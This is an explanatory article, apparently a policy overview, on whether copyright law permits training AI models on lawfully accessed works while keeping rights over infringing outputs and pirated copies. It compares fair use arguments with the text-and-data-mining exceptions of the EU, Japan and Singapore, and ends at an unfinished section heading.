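# Copyright reform that permits AI training on lawfully accessed works and keeps rights over outputs and infringing copies

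## How copyright applies to training a model and to using it

Developers train the models behind generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, by running software over a very large collection of text, images, sound or code and adjusting the model until it can produce similar material. Much of that collection is under copyright, and whether developers need permission to use it, or must pay, is disputed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reports that dozens of lawsuits on the issue were pending in the United States alone by May 2025.

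Several laws and many proposals let developers train AI models on works they can lawfully access, but keep copyright in force against pirated copies and against outputs (the text, images, sound or code that a system returns to its user) that reproduce a protected work. What such a law changes depends on what copyright already controls, which is less than people often assume.

### What copyright controls

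Copyright is a set of exclusive rights in creative works such as books, songs, artworks, films, news articles and software. Only the rights holder (the author, publisher, label or other owner of the copyright) may use the work in certain ways or allow others to do so. These uses include copying the work, distributing it and communicating it to the public, according to *Copyright and AI* (2024), from the British government's Intellectual Property Office.

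Arguments about AI and copyright mostly concern two rights. The reproduction right covers copying, and European Union law defines it very broadly to include temporary and permanent copies of all or part of a work. The right of making available to the public covers putting a work where people can access it from a place and at a time they choose, such as on a website. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes both definitions from a 2001 directive. As an Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar advises the EU's Court of Justice by proposing rulings, and this opinion concerns the court's first generative AI case, a Hungarian web publisher's claim against Google. The US statute instead lists reproduction, distribution, public performance, public display, and the preparation of derivative works such as translations and abridgments.

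Someone who borrows a novel and learns from it how to pace a chapter doesn't need permission, because reading makes no copy. A computer, however, must copy a file to process it, and copyright can apply to training mainly because of those copies.

A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work, usually given for money. An exception is a rule that permits a use without a licence, such as quoting a reasonable amount of one work in another. Many laws place AI training under an exception for text and data mining (TDM), which the EU defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. An exception that covers the copies made to train a model is a training exception, whatever name the law uses.

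Copyright is also limited to expression, so anyone may use a work's facts, ideas and style. If a novel is about a lighthouse keeper who shelters a fugitive, another writer may use that premise, the real history of lighthouse lamps that the book recounts, and the author's spare, clipped style. Copyright protects the author's sentences. It also protects the detailed sequence of scenes and the characters as the author drew them, to an extent that courts have to decide case by case. In US law, the reproduction right covers even copies that differ considerably from the original, as long as they remain substantially similar to it. Szpunar makes a similar distinction for the separate right that EU law gives to press publishers. According to the summary published as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), that right protects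 the investment in a publication and doesn't give anyone a monopoly on the news.

### One novel in the training pipeline

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model on the lighthouse novel, which came out in 2015 and is still on sale as an ebook.

The developer first needs a file. It can buy the ebook, license it, scrape chapters that the author has posted on a website, or download it from a shadow library, an online collection that distributes books without the rights holders' permission. Each route puts a new copy on the developer's disk, so each involves the reproduction right. The routes differ in whether the developer has lawful access, meaning that it reached the work legally, by purchase, by subscription or because the work was openly published on the web. Lawful access alone does not give the developer permission to copy. Posting three chapters for readers does not license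 anyone to train on them, so a developer that copies them needs a licence or an exception.

Next the file goes into a dataset. Developers make further copies when they move works between storage systems, convert them to other formats and save filtered versions. Some datasets also hold the same work more than once. The Pile, a large public collection of training text, includes several copies of documents from many of its sources. If the developer abridges or rewrites the novel while preparing it, the derivative-work right may also apply, and removing the author's name and the title may breach a separate US rule that protects such information. Most commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed, or did not dispute, that collecting and preparing data involves the reproduction right. Deleting the files after training does not undo the copying, and public reporting indicates that major developers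 often keep their datasets for later projects.

Training itself adds more copies. The developer loads the dataset onto fast storage, and software then feeds it to the model in batches. For Llama 3, Meta's family of models, one example in a batch could run from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest could hold a novel of ordinary length. These batch copies may last only briefly. In US law a copy counts only if it persists for "more than transitory duration", and courts have applied that test differently. In *MAI v. Peak*, the court treated a program loaded into a computer's memory long enough for a technician to diagnose faults as a copy, but in *Cartoon Network v. CSC*, the court did not treat pieces of a television stream buffered for no more than 1.2 seconds as copies. The question may matter little in practice, because the developer has already made many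 durable copies.

In *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, Lucchi and Dornis (2025) argue that training a model may involve reproduction under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, and Szpunar concludes that it does.

The software then adjusts the model's weights, which is the purpose of training. A neural network is a mathematical function with a general structure and a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In a simplified example from the Copyright Office, the function is 2*x* + 5, where the structure is *ax* + *b* and the weights are 2 and 5. If the input is 2, the function returns 9. If the right answer was 11, training software would raise one or both weights slightly and try again on the next example. A language model has billions of weights, which start as random numbers. The software takes a stretch of the novel, has the model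 assign a probability to each possible next token, compares the result with what the author wrote, and shifts the weights slightly to make the author's choice more probable. It does the same for every other text in the dataset.

No copyright law lists changing a number among its exclusive rights, so adjusting a model's weights is not in itself a use that copyright covers. Copyright applies at this step only if the finished weights contain the novel's own expression in a form from which someone can recover it, and experts and courts disagree about whether they do. The question matters a good deal for models that developers release to the public. Users downloaded the weights of one version of Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a single month, and if those weights contained a copy of the novel, each download would have copied it again.

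Once the model is in service, a reader may ask a chatbot for a summary of the lighthouse novel. The system may then use retrieval, which means that it fetches documents and bases its answer on them. In one design, the developer builds a database in advance. The researchers who introduced the technique downloaded Wikipedia and cut it into pieces of 100 words. In another design, the system queries a search engine when the question arrives, pulls the full text of the top results and adds it to the user's prompt. Both designs make copies at a different time and for a different purpose than training does, so a law that settles training does not necessarily settle retrieval. Szpunar's test for press articles depends on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or another technical barrier to reach the text, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that a reader no longer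 needs the original.

The last step is the output. If the chatbot prints the novel's opening chapter, it reproduces the work, and the company that runs the service may also be communicating it to the public. The Intellectual Property Office takes the same view of any unlicensed output that contains a substantial part of a work. If the chatbot gives the year of publication and the gist of the reviews, or writes a new story about another lighthouse in the same clipped style, it copies nothing that copyright protects. Cases between these are harder. A scene-by-scene retelling in new words can still infringe, and *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar reached a similar conclusion about news, that paraphrasing alone does not keep an answer from infringing.

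### Fair use and the three-step test

That an act falls under an exclusive right is only half of the legal question. The other half is whether some rule excuses it.

In the United States the main defence is fair use, under which courts weigh four factors to decide whether an unlicensed use is lawful. The statute, as published on GovInfo, lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The second is the nature of the work, which tends to weigh against copying the lighthouse novel because fiction is closer to the core of copyright than a table of tides. The third is how much of the work was used. Here the developer copied all of it, though readers of the outputs may see none. The fourth is the effect on the work's market or value,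 which can include lost sales and lost licence fees. No single factor is decisive, and the developer bears the burden of proof. Nobody can be sure whether a use is fair until a court rules, and both sides have to pay for the litigation.

The three-step test is a treaty rule about which exceptions a country may write into its law. Under Article 10 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996), exceptions must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Opponents of a training exception can argue that training on nearly everything is hardly a special case, that selling training licences is now a normal way to exploit a work, and that the harm to authors is unreasonable. Szpunar goes through the three steps and finds no reason in them to read the EU's mining exception as excluding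 training. The British government thought that an exception with few or no restrictions might be hard to reconcile with the country's treaty obligations.

### The reform as a set of rules

The design that this body of law and proposals has in common comes apart into a handful of rules:

1. A developer may copy works in order to train a model, for profit or not, if it has lawful access to them.
2. Pirated copies stay unlawful, and the training exception does not excuse a developer who uses them.
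3. Outputs that reproduce protected expression stay unlawful without a licence, even if the training was lawful.
4. In some versions, a rights holder may opt out, that is, declare that a work is not available for training. The developer then needs a licence for it.
5. In some versions, developers must pay rights holders, whether or not the rights holders could have refused.

Szpunar's reading of existing EU law contains the first four. Training is generally permitted, with two limits that Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *EuGH-Gutachten*: developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or break technical protections, and rights holders may object, in machine-readable form if the content is online. Outputs remain subject to publishers' rights. None of this is settled, because the judges began their deliberations in November 2026 and the opinion does not bind them.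 Szpunar also advised them not to answer the questions about training at all, because there was a lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he described some of the views on such hypothetical matters as provisional. The exception that Britain put out for consultation in December 2024, and later dropped, was similar and included a duty on developers to disclose their sources. The government said it would not introduce the exception without that duty.

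A legislature can adopt some of these rules without the others. It could permit training with no opt-out and still forbid copied outputs, or it could remove the right to refuse and keep a right to be paid. A Belgian law on streaming, unrelated to AI, already separates permission from payment. Authors and performers who have signed over their exclusive rights to a producer can still claim payment from the streaming services, and they cannot waive or transfer that claim. Szpunar examined the law in a second opinion, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). In his view, EU law does not in principle rule out such a split, provided that authors can still allow the use free of charge, but some of the Belgian details go too far.

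Selling lawful access can also bring in money by itself, since a publisher that sells subscriptions to an archive can charge more to a subscriber who plans to train a model on it. This does little for a novelist whose chapters are free to read online.

Much of the policy debate is about three regimes, which differ mainly in what a rights holder's silence means for training. Full licensing forbids training unless the rights holder agrees, an exception with an opt-out allows it unless the rights holder objects, and an unconditional exception allows it even if the rights holder objects. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta helped to fund, describes the choice as a trade-off with no arrangement that is best for both sides, since easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for those who own it. That seems right regardless of who funded the brief. In the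 table, "unconditional" means without opt-out or payment; whether such an exception also covers pirated copies depends on how the legislature words it.

| Act | Full licensing | Exception with opt-out | Unconditional exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a lawfully accessed copy | Rights holder may forbid it, and need do nothing | Rights holder may forbid it by opting out | Nobody may forbid it |
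| Training on a pirated copy | Rights holder may forbid it | Rights holder may forbid it | Rights holder may forbid it only if the law still requires lawful access |
| Output that reproduces protected expression | Rights holder may forbid it | Rights holder may forbid it | Rights holder may forbid it |
| Output that takes only facts, ideas or style | Nobody may forbid it | Nobody may forbid it | Nobody may forbid it |

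## The argument for controlling outputs instead of training

The case for permitting AI training and controlling outputs combines a theory of what copyright protects with a claim about the cost of asking every rights holder for permission. Legal scholars had set out both before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### Copies that nobody reads

A search engine copies web pages to index them, and no person reads those copies. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued in 2009 that copyright should generally not restrict such copying. *Non-Expressive Use*, a short account on his website, defines the term as copying that does not communicate a work's expression to any human reader. He counts machine learning as an example, along with search and plagiarism detection.

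Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, bases the argument on the structure of US law. He claims that copyright exists to let authors control how their original expression reaches the public, and that the ban on copying serves that end. Several doctrines fit this reading. Courts judge whether two works are too similar by how they would strike an ordinary observer, and they generally don't treat an unpublished draft as infringing. If a novelist copied a page of the lighthouse novel and then rewrote it until nothing of the original remained, a court would normally look only at what the novelist published.

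On this view, fair use should excuse copying that doesn't threaten to replace the author's expression. The film *Rear Window* added a great deal to the short story behind it but still needed a licence, because it brought the story's expression to new audiences. 2 Live Crew's parody of "Pretty Woman" didn't threaten to replace the original song.

US courts have often reached the results that the theory predicts. In 1992 an appeals court let the games publisher Accolade copy Sega's console code to learn how to make its own games run on the console. Courts later let a plagiarism checker store student essays and let Google scan whole library books to make them searchable. Some authors welcome these rulings. Authors Alliance's *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024) credits them with making web search and data-mining research possible.

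Sag then argues that a generative model belongs with these technologies, as long as it doesn't ordinarily reproduce the expression in its training data. A new lighthouse story from a chatbot may be as expressive as any novel, but it gives new readers none of the original author's expression.

This last step has the least support in the case law. The courts called the copying transformative, meaning roughly that it served a different purpose from the original. "Non-expressive use" is Sag's term, which he offers as a better explanation of what they did. The Motion Picture Association told the U.S. Copyright Office that courts have never recognised such a doctrine. Courts have also found that some copying for machine learning is not fair use. In February 2025 a trial court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to develop a competing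 research tool. The court distinguished the Sega line of cases because the rival in those cases had to copy code to reach its functional parts. A federal appeals court also rejected ROSS's fair use defence in September 2026, though it distinguished the tool from generative AI.

Sag also attaches conditions. He does not count training on a text as non-expressive use if the model memorises it. *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (Sag 2023) proposes practices to reduce the risk of memorisation. Filters that block copied outputs should help a developer's defence, and a court might hold it against the developer if it evaded paywalls or ignored opt-outs. Sag is less strict about shadow libraries than most versions of the reform are. Commercial developers who use them arguably undermine the incentives that copyright creates, but he would not make lawful access an absolute rule. If no publisher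 would sell a copy without a contract forbidding analysis, he thinks it "a bit churlish" to blame the developer for finding one elsewhere. A legislature that wants a firm ban on pirated sources therefore needs another reason for it.

In *Fair Learning*, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey (2021) would presume that copying is for a fair purpose when its aim is to learn from a work's unprotected parts. A self-driving car's software, for example, needs photographs of stop signs. The photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and composition, which are of no use to the car, and nobody owns the fact that a stop sign is in the picture. But the software can learn that fact only by copying the whole photograph, so requiring permission would give the photographer control over the fact. Lost fees for training licences would not normally defeat the fair use defence, but direct interference with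 the work's core market could.

Lemley and Casey accept that the principle fits a stop-sign detector better than a song generator. A system trained on pop songs in order to write pop songs uses them for their expression, and they say that fair use then becomes a "tougher" question. They suggest that the law might still protect the learning and judge the outputs separately, as it does for a person who learns music by singing other people's songs. But a system designed to write new songs in Taylor Swift's style seems to them more like a substitute than a transformation. Anyone who cites *Fair Learning* to defend a general chatbot is relying on the most tentative part of the article.

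### The cost of asking everyone

Lemley and Casey also argue that a developer cannot find all the owners of the works in a training set, let alone bargain with them. There may be millions of owners, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. If the developer uses the works anyway, US law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each registered work. In their view, a right to refuse would therefore stop the use, or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already collected data for other purposes, and the owners would still not be paid.

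As an invented example, suppose a developer wants ten million works, each worth one dollar to it, and finding and dealing with each owner costs fifty dollars. The works are worth $10 million but the deals would cost $500 million, so no deal happens even if every owner would have accepted fifty cents. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre, made this case in its comments on the British government's December 2024 consultation. It argued that even Roald Dahl's collected works would be worth a pittance within a vast training set. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*, adds that such small sums would have to be paid in bulk to collecting societies or large publishers, and that creators would see little of the money.

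The argument is sound against requiring individual permission, but it does not show that owners should receive nothing. A levy or a statutory licence would also avoid the ten million negotiations, and Lemley and Casey themselves point out that Congress created compulsory licences for many uses because bargaining was impractical. The whole collection can also be worth a lot even if each work is worth very little, because removing one novel hardly changes a model but removing all the novels would change it a great deal.

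### Proposals built on the split

*Permission to Learn*, by the British think tank Onward, turns these arguments into a proposal for the UK. The UK's existing exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access. Onward would extend it to commercial use, as in Japan and Singapore, with no opt-out, and would keep protection against infringing outputs. It describes training as learning, and thinks courts can best assess copying when they have an output to examine.

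The proposal depends heavily on output law, which Onward concedes is unsettled. If a model returns several paragraphs of a news article, Onward considers it unclear whether the result is a reproduction, an adaptation or a new work. Onward's economic case is also weaker than it looks. It cites an estimate that Britain could lose £106–175 billion by 2035 if it misses the benefits of AI, compared with £8.3 billion of creative activity plausibly at risk. A licensing rule would cost Britain the larger sum only if it kept AI tools away from British users, and Onward itself expects that developers would mostly go on training abroad.

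ICLE argues that if AI developers can train on works more freely, creators should have stronger rights over outputs than the law now gives them. It compares copyright to a hydraulic system, in which pressure at one point causes movement at another. It suggests that creators should be able to challenge outputs that come too close to their works, control the use of their name and likeness, and perhaps share the revenue from outputs that substantially resemble their works.

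The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published Biga's Meta-funded brief in September 2026. Biga argues that creators keep their rights even under liberal training rules, because copyright still applies to what a trained system generates. He writes that training is not necessarily the most effective point at which to protect them. He nevertheless prefers an opt-out to an unrestricted exception. In his central scenario, an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and an opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that compared with a rule requiring prior permission. The right to refuse would therefore cost the remaining €258 billion. These figures depend on the assumption that requiring permission would slow AI development substantially. The brief also excludes AI-generated outputs from its scope, so it offers no evidence for its suggestion that creators are well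 protected there.

### Whether training uses the expression itself

Rights holders reject the claim that developers want only ideas and facts. The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that developers seek out published books for their expressive content, because good prose teaches a model about story structure and character. The Association of American Publishers argued that training extracts nothing except expression, since the software processes an author's words in the order the author put them.

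The Copyright Office largely agrees. It calls the non-expressive argument "mistaken" for models that generate expressive content. Language models absorb how writers choose and arrange words across whole documents. Developers of image models often choose attractive stock photographs, even though street cameras could supply plainer pictures of the same world. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) also finds that the blanket argument fails when a model can produce expressive works. There is a related doubt about the EU's mining exceptions. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), legislators in 2019 probably had search and statistical analysis in mind.

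Sag replies that a model can learn from expression without taking it, just as another writer may borrow the lighthouse author's clipped style. His term follows copyright's distinction between ideas and expression. He sees outputs that express something new and copy nobody as a sign that the system is working.

Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, shows that the two sides are partly using the word "expression" in different senses. If it means the choices that make up a work, training uses it. If it means only what would infringe when copied into a new work, training usually doesn't use it, but neither does a human author learning to write, and copyright does not exempt all human learning. If it means what a reader feels, a computer doesn't use it, because a computer feels nothing. Brauneis thinks the law should ignore this last difference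 between people and computers, because copyright protects what works teach people as well as the pleasure they give.

The Copyright Office takes a middle position. It thinks that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the model is for. Training for research, or for a closed system that moderates content, is among the most transformative uses. Training an image model further on a popular cartoon so that it can draw the characters is among the least. Using a music model to generate new recordings for the same listeners is "at best, modestly transformative", while using it to remove distortion from recordings is more so. Effective limits on outputs also strengthen the developer's case for fair use.

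This approach does not cleanly separate inputs from outputs, because the legality of copying a song in January may depend on a product the developer launches in June. A court applying fair use can handle that, but the approach gives a developer deciding what to copy much less guidance than a statute that permits training.

### The comparison with a human reader

Two federal judges in California disagreed about this comparison in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup wrote that "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts", and that it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they draw on a book they have read. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the analogy between teaching children to write and training a model. According to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026), both rulings suggest that training may be fair use, but neither protects developers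 who acquired works unlawfully.

The Copyright Office objects to the comparison with human learning on two grounds. People remember imperfectly, while training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. People also have no general licence to copy works to learn from them. A student who wants to read every book in a library has to borrow or buy them and may not copy the collection. Brauneis adds that human authors pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from.

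Onward answers the objection about scale by saying that copyright has never limited how many texts one may learn from, and gives the example of a doctoral student who reads thousands. This is true, but the law may have no such limit only because no person could read enough to make one necessary. Brauneis argues similarly that the exclusive rights leave reading unrestricted on the assumption that readers have human limits.

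Lemley and Casey have a better answer on copying, which is that reading on a screen also makes copies, so a strict rule against copying would catch human readers as well as machines. They would extend fair learning to people, including the Texaco scientists who lost a well-known case over photocopied journal articles even though they wanted only the data. This answers the challenge in University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* by accepting, at least in part, that any argument excusing the machine excuses a person even more easily. That could be expensive for scientific publishers, since most of their readers want the facts.

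A lawful-access condition addresses part of the problem, because the developer has to buy the lighthouse novel as a reader would, for the price of one ebook. But the reader may go on to publish a few novels, while the model can write for millions of users. Comparing training to reading does not settle whether that difference should affect the price.

### Licences that developers already buy

Existing training licences show that developers can bargain with some copyright owners. ICLE acknowledges that some media companies have struck deals, and Onward expects more deals for private archives and specialist databases. The publishers' association told the Copyright Office that no single work is necessary for training. A developer that cannot license one novel can use another, so it does not need to reach every owner.

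Defenders of an exception reply that the gaps would not be random. ICLE argues that a model trained only on works with an organised seller would reflect the views of those who have lawyers and licensing departments, and Lemley and Casey expect gaps in the data to make systems less accurate and less fair. They also find the lost-fees argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitled them to charge it. Courts rejected the lost-fees argument in two cases about scanned library books, but *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* considers the question open again because the earlier AI cases did not concern generative systems. Some deals are also poor evidence of a market in training data. Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI was about outputs, according to a *Wired* article that Currier (2025) reproduces.

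The deals show that the market failure is only partial. Bargaining can work where one company owns a large archive, but not for an old blog whose author nobody can trace. High bargaining costs therefore justify an exception for the blog but not for the archive. An opt-out roughly makes this distinction, since a publisher with a licensing department can refuse and then sell a license. However, it also lets developers use the work of living authors who never heard that they could object.

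### Whether control of outputs comes too late

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, warn that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a machine supplies cheap substitutes. A rule against copied outputs does not protect artists from this harm, known as market dilution, if no substitute copies a particular picture. Onward itself says that withdrawing permission after training is technically infeasible, so an author who wants to refuse must do so before training.

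Sag would answer the first complaint by saying that copyright permits this kind of competition. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that the primary aim of copyright is to promote progress, not to reward labour. Outputs have one advantage for enforcement because people can see them. Onward points out that it is hard to tell whether a work was in a training set, whereas an author who finds her own chapter in a chatbot's answer has evidence to show a judge. The R Street Institute thinks judges are well able to decide such cases. ICLE suggests a system like YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploaded videos against registered works. But most YouTube videos are public and most chatbot answers aren't, so authors would depend on the developer to run the checks.

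### Disputes that evidence could settle

New facts could change some minds in this debate. Sag already accepts that memorised text falls outside his theory, so measurements of memorisation could change his answer for a given model. Evidence could also show what licences cost, how much worse a model becomes when developers leave out works they cannot license, and whether companies move their training abroad. The figures Onward and Biga rely on are forecasts about such things.

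Brauneis opposes a blanket exemption even when he assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model never produces anything substantially similar to its training works. He thinks copyright protects a work's value in educating people, including future authors, while Sag thinks it protects control over how expression reaches the public. Lemley and Casey have a similar disagreement with the Copyright Office. They want the law to treat robots and humans alike, while the Office sees no reason to allow more copying when a computer does it.

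A legislature that agrees with Sag can permit training without knowing what licences cost, but one that agrees with Brauneis needs that evidence. If the costs prove prohibitive, it could permit training but still require payment.

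## How laws word a training exception

Three legislatures had already written training exceptions when chatbots became popular. Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018, the EU adopted its copyright directive in 2019, and Singapore passed a new Copyright Act in 2021. The wording of these laws now determines whether a news publisher can refuse to let a company train on its articles.

### The EU's two exceptions

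*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which member states must write into their own laws. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, when they mine works for scientific research. Article 4 does not limit who may mine works or why, so companies can rely on it for profit. Both exceptions require lawful access to the works.

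Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* says Article 4 is open to a much broader class of users than Article 3 but is considerably narrower in scope. Rights holders can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3. A publisher may take measures to protect its servers if a university's software sends too many requests, but Wolters Kluwer explains that the publisher may not use these measures for purely commercial reasons.

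The same division applies to contracts. Article 7 of the directive makes a contract term unenforceable if it conflicts with Article 3, but not if it conflicts with Article 4. A ban on mining in a newspaper's subscription terms therefore binds a company but not a university.

The two exceptions also differ in how long copies may be kept. A university may keep its copies for research, including to verify results, if it stores them with what the Irish Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Summary articles of Directive EU 2019/790* calls an appropriate level of security. A company may keep its copies only for as long as mining requires. The directive sets no period in months or years. A developer that finishes one model and saves the dataset for the next would have to argue that both models are part of the same mining, and a court might not agree.

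Neither Article 3 nor Article 4 of the directive requires payment. The preamble justifies this for Article 3 on the grounds that research mining does little, if any, harm to rights holders. That reasoning fits a university counting word frequencies better than a company selling a chatbot, and the preamble does not repeat it for Article 4.

The exception in Article 4 of the directive overrides rights in computer programs, but the one in Article 3 does not, so a developer that wants to train on software code needs Article 4 even if it is a university. Both exceptions permit only copying and extraction. They do not allow anyone to publish a work, whether in a dataset or in a chatbot's answers.

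The line between research and business is hard to draw in practice. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied Germany's version of Article 3 to LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a dataset of images and captions. Companies have trained commercial image generators on LAION's datasets. These companies still need Article 4 for the copies they make themselves, but the research exception has already covered much of the collecting.

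### Japan's test of enjoyment

In Japan, whether a use is allowed depends mainly on its purpose. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. An engineer who plays a film to test a new screen, for example, isn't enjoying it in this sense, unlike someone watching it at home. The article lists data analysis as another example, defining it as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of a large number of works. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to Sag's idea of non-expressive use.

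The permission covers more than copying, so a company may pass a dataset to another company for training. The article does not require lawful access, and it gives rights holders no opt-out or payment.

The exception's main limit is a proviso that excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. This resembles the last part of the three-step test, but a court applies the proviso to one developer's conduct, while the treaty test applies to a country's legislation.

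Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on both parts of the article in March 2024, under the English title *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Under the guidance, which does not bind courts, the exception is unavailable if any of a developer's purposes is to have the model output the creative expression in its training works. For example, a developer that further trains an image model on one illustrator's pictures needs a licence if it wants the model to reproduce parts of them. The exception generally still applies if the developer wants only the illustrator's style, although the agency warns that one artist's pictures may have protected expression in common as well as a style.

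The agency's standard example of unreasonable prejudice is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Under the guidance, the proviso may also apply to a developer that bypasses a website's block on AI crawlers, if the circumstances suggest that the site's owner will sell the content as a database for analysis. An owner's statement objecting to training does not trigger the proviso by itself, and neither does the prospect that the model will compete with the owner by producing works in a similar style.

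A Japanese newspaper with a data product therefore has something close to an opt-out, but a novelist who posts chapters for readers doesn't. This roughly follows the argument from bargaining costs, since the law protects owners when a developer could have bought the data. The law also favors owners who can afford to build a database.

### Singapore's computational data analysis

Singapore's section 244 permits copying for "computational data analysis". According to National Law Review's summary of the definition, this includes using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example of a type of information in order to improve a program. The second use describes training quite well, since a developer uses the lighthouse novel as an example of prose to make a program better at prose. But the Act's illustration is a program that learns to recognise images,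 and someone could argue that writing is a different function. Bird & Bird's *Coming Up in Singapore* found the exact reach of the exception unclear for this sort of reason.

Singapore's exception, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, sets conditions that Japan's law lacks. The developer must have lawful access to the material and may use its copy only for analysis or preparation for analysis. It may supply the copy to others only so they can verify its results or collaborate on related research or study. The exception also covers communicating a work to the public, according to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore*, but the limits on supply make this much narrower than it sounds.

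These limits could matter a good deal to the data trade. A firm that scrapes news sites and sells the results to model developers supplies copies for a purpose that the section does not list. A developer that hires a contractor to process its data may have a similar problem. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) covers outsourcing, along with the exception's territorial scope and the consequences of breaking a condition.

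Singapore gives rights holders no opt-out, and section 187 of the Act prevents them from creating one by contract. Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists this among the exception's main features, along with its coverage of commercial use. Rights holders dislike the rule, and Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, objects that it practically stops them from using contract terms against AI developers who take their content for commercial gain.

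The condition of lawful access could undermine the ban on contrary contracts. Trina Ha, then chief legal counsel of Singapore's intellectual property office, explained in Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 a game changer* that a user who breaches a database's terms of use does not have lawful access. If those terms could include "no data analysis", a publisher could regain the power to refuse analysis that section 187 takes away. The Act prevents this by disregarding void terms when determining whether access is lawful. A publisher can still limit access to paying subscribers, but subscribers don't lose lawful access by breaching a term that forbids them to analyse what they read.

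Publishers in Singapore can still use digital locks. Technology companies asked Singapore for permission to break them for data analysis, but according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the government refused because this would undermine the lawful-access safeguard and the licensing of training data. This partly answers Stephens's complaint, because a publisher that cannot forbid analysis can still decide who gets access and at what price. Creative First nevertheless calls the remaining protection "exceedingly thin", partly because section 244 allows infringing source copies in some circumstances.

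| | EU, Article 3 | EU, Article 4 | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore, section 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Commercial use | Scientific research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful access | Required | Required | Not in the text | Required |
| Opt-out | No | Yes | No, but the proviso may protect data products | No |
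| Can a contract forbid the use? | No | Yes | The article is silent | No |
| Keeping copies | For research and verification, stored securely | As long as mining requires | As far as the purpose requires | No fixed limit, but only for analysis |

### One company and three news sites

Suppose a company wants to train a commercial language model on three news sites. The *Courier* is free to read and carries no objection to training. The *Herald* is also free but reserves its rights in a machine-readable notice. The *Ledger* is behind a paywall, and the company subscribes under terms that forbid data mining. Assume the local law applies to the training and the company does not want the model to repeat any articles.

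In the EU the company cannot use Article 3, because it is not a research organisation. If Article 4 covers this kind of training, the company may copy the *Courier* without asking. It needs a licence for the *Herald*, which has opted out, and for the *Ledger*. The *Ledger* subscription gives the company lawful access, but nothing in the directive overrides the subscription's term against mining.

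Singapore's law would let the company train on all three. The *Herald*'s notice does not affect the exception, provided that it is only a notice and the company does not break a digital lock to get past it. Section 187 makes the *Ledger*'s term void, so an ordinary subscription also allows training. Publishers may respond by raising prices for corporate subscribers or refusing to sell to AI companies.

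Under Japanese law, the company may use the *Courier*. It can probably use the *Herald* too, unless the *Herald* blocks AI crawlers and sells, or is preparing to sell, its archive for data analysis. Copying the *Ledger* may not infringe copyright, but Article 30-4 has no clause that overrides contrary contracts, so the *Ledger* might still sue for breach of its terms. If the *Ledger* also sells a data feed for training, it has a good argument that the company should have bought the feed.

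A partner then wants to train on the company's dataset too. Japanese law allows the company to share it for that purpose. Singapore's law allows sharing only for verification or for joint research related to the company's own analysis. The EU exception permits copying but not distribution, so the partner would be safer making its own copies from the sites, but the *Courier* may have opted out by then.

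### Whether the EU wording covers generative AI

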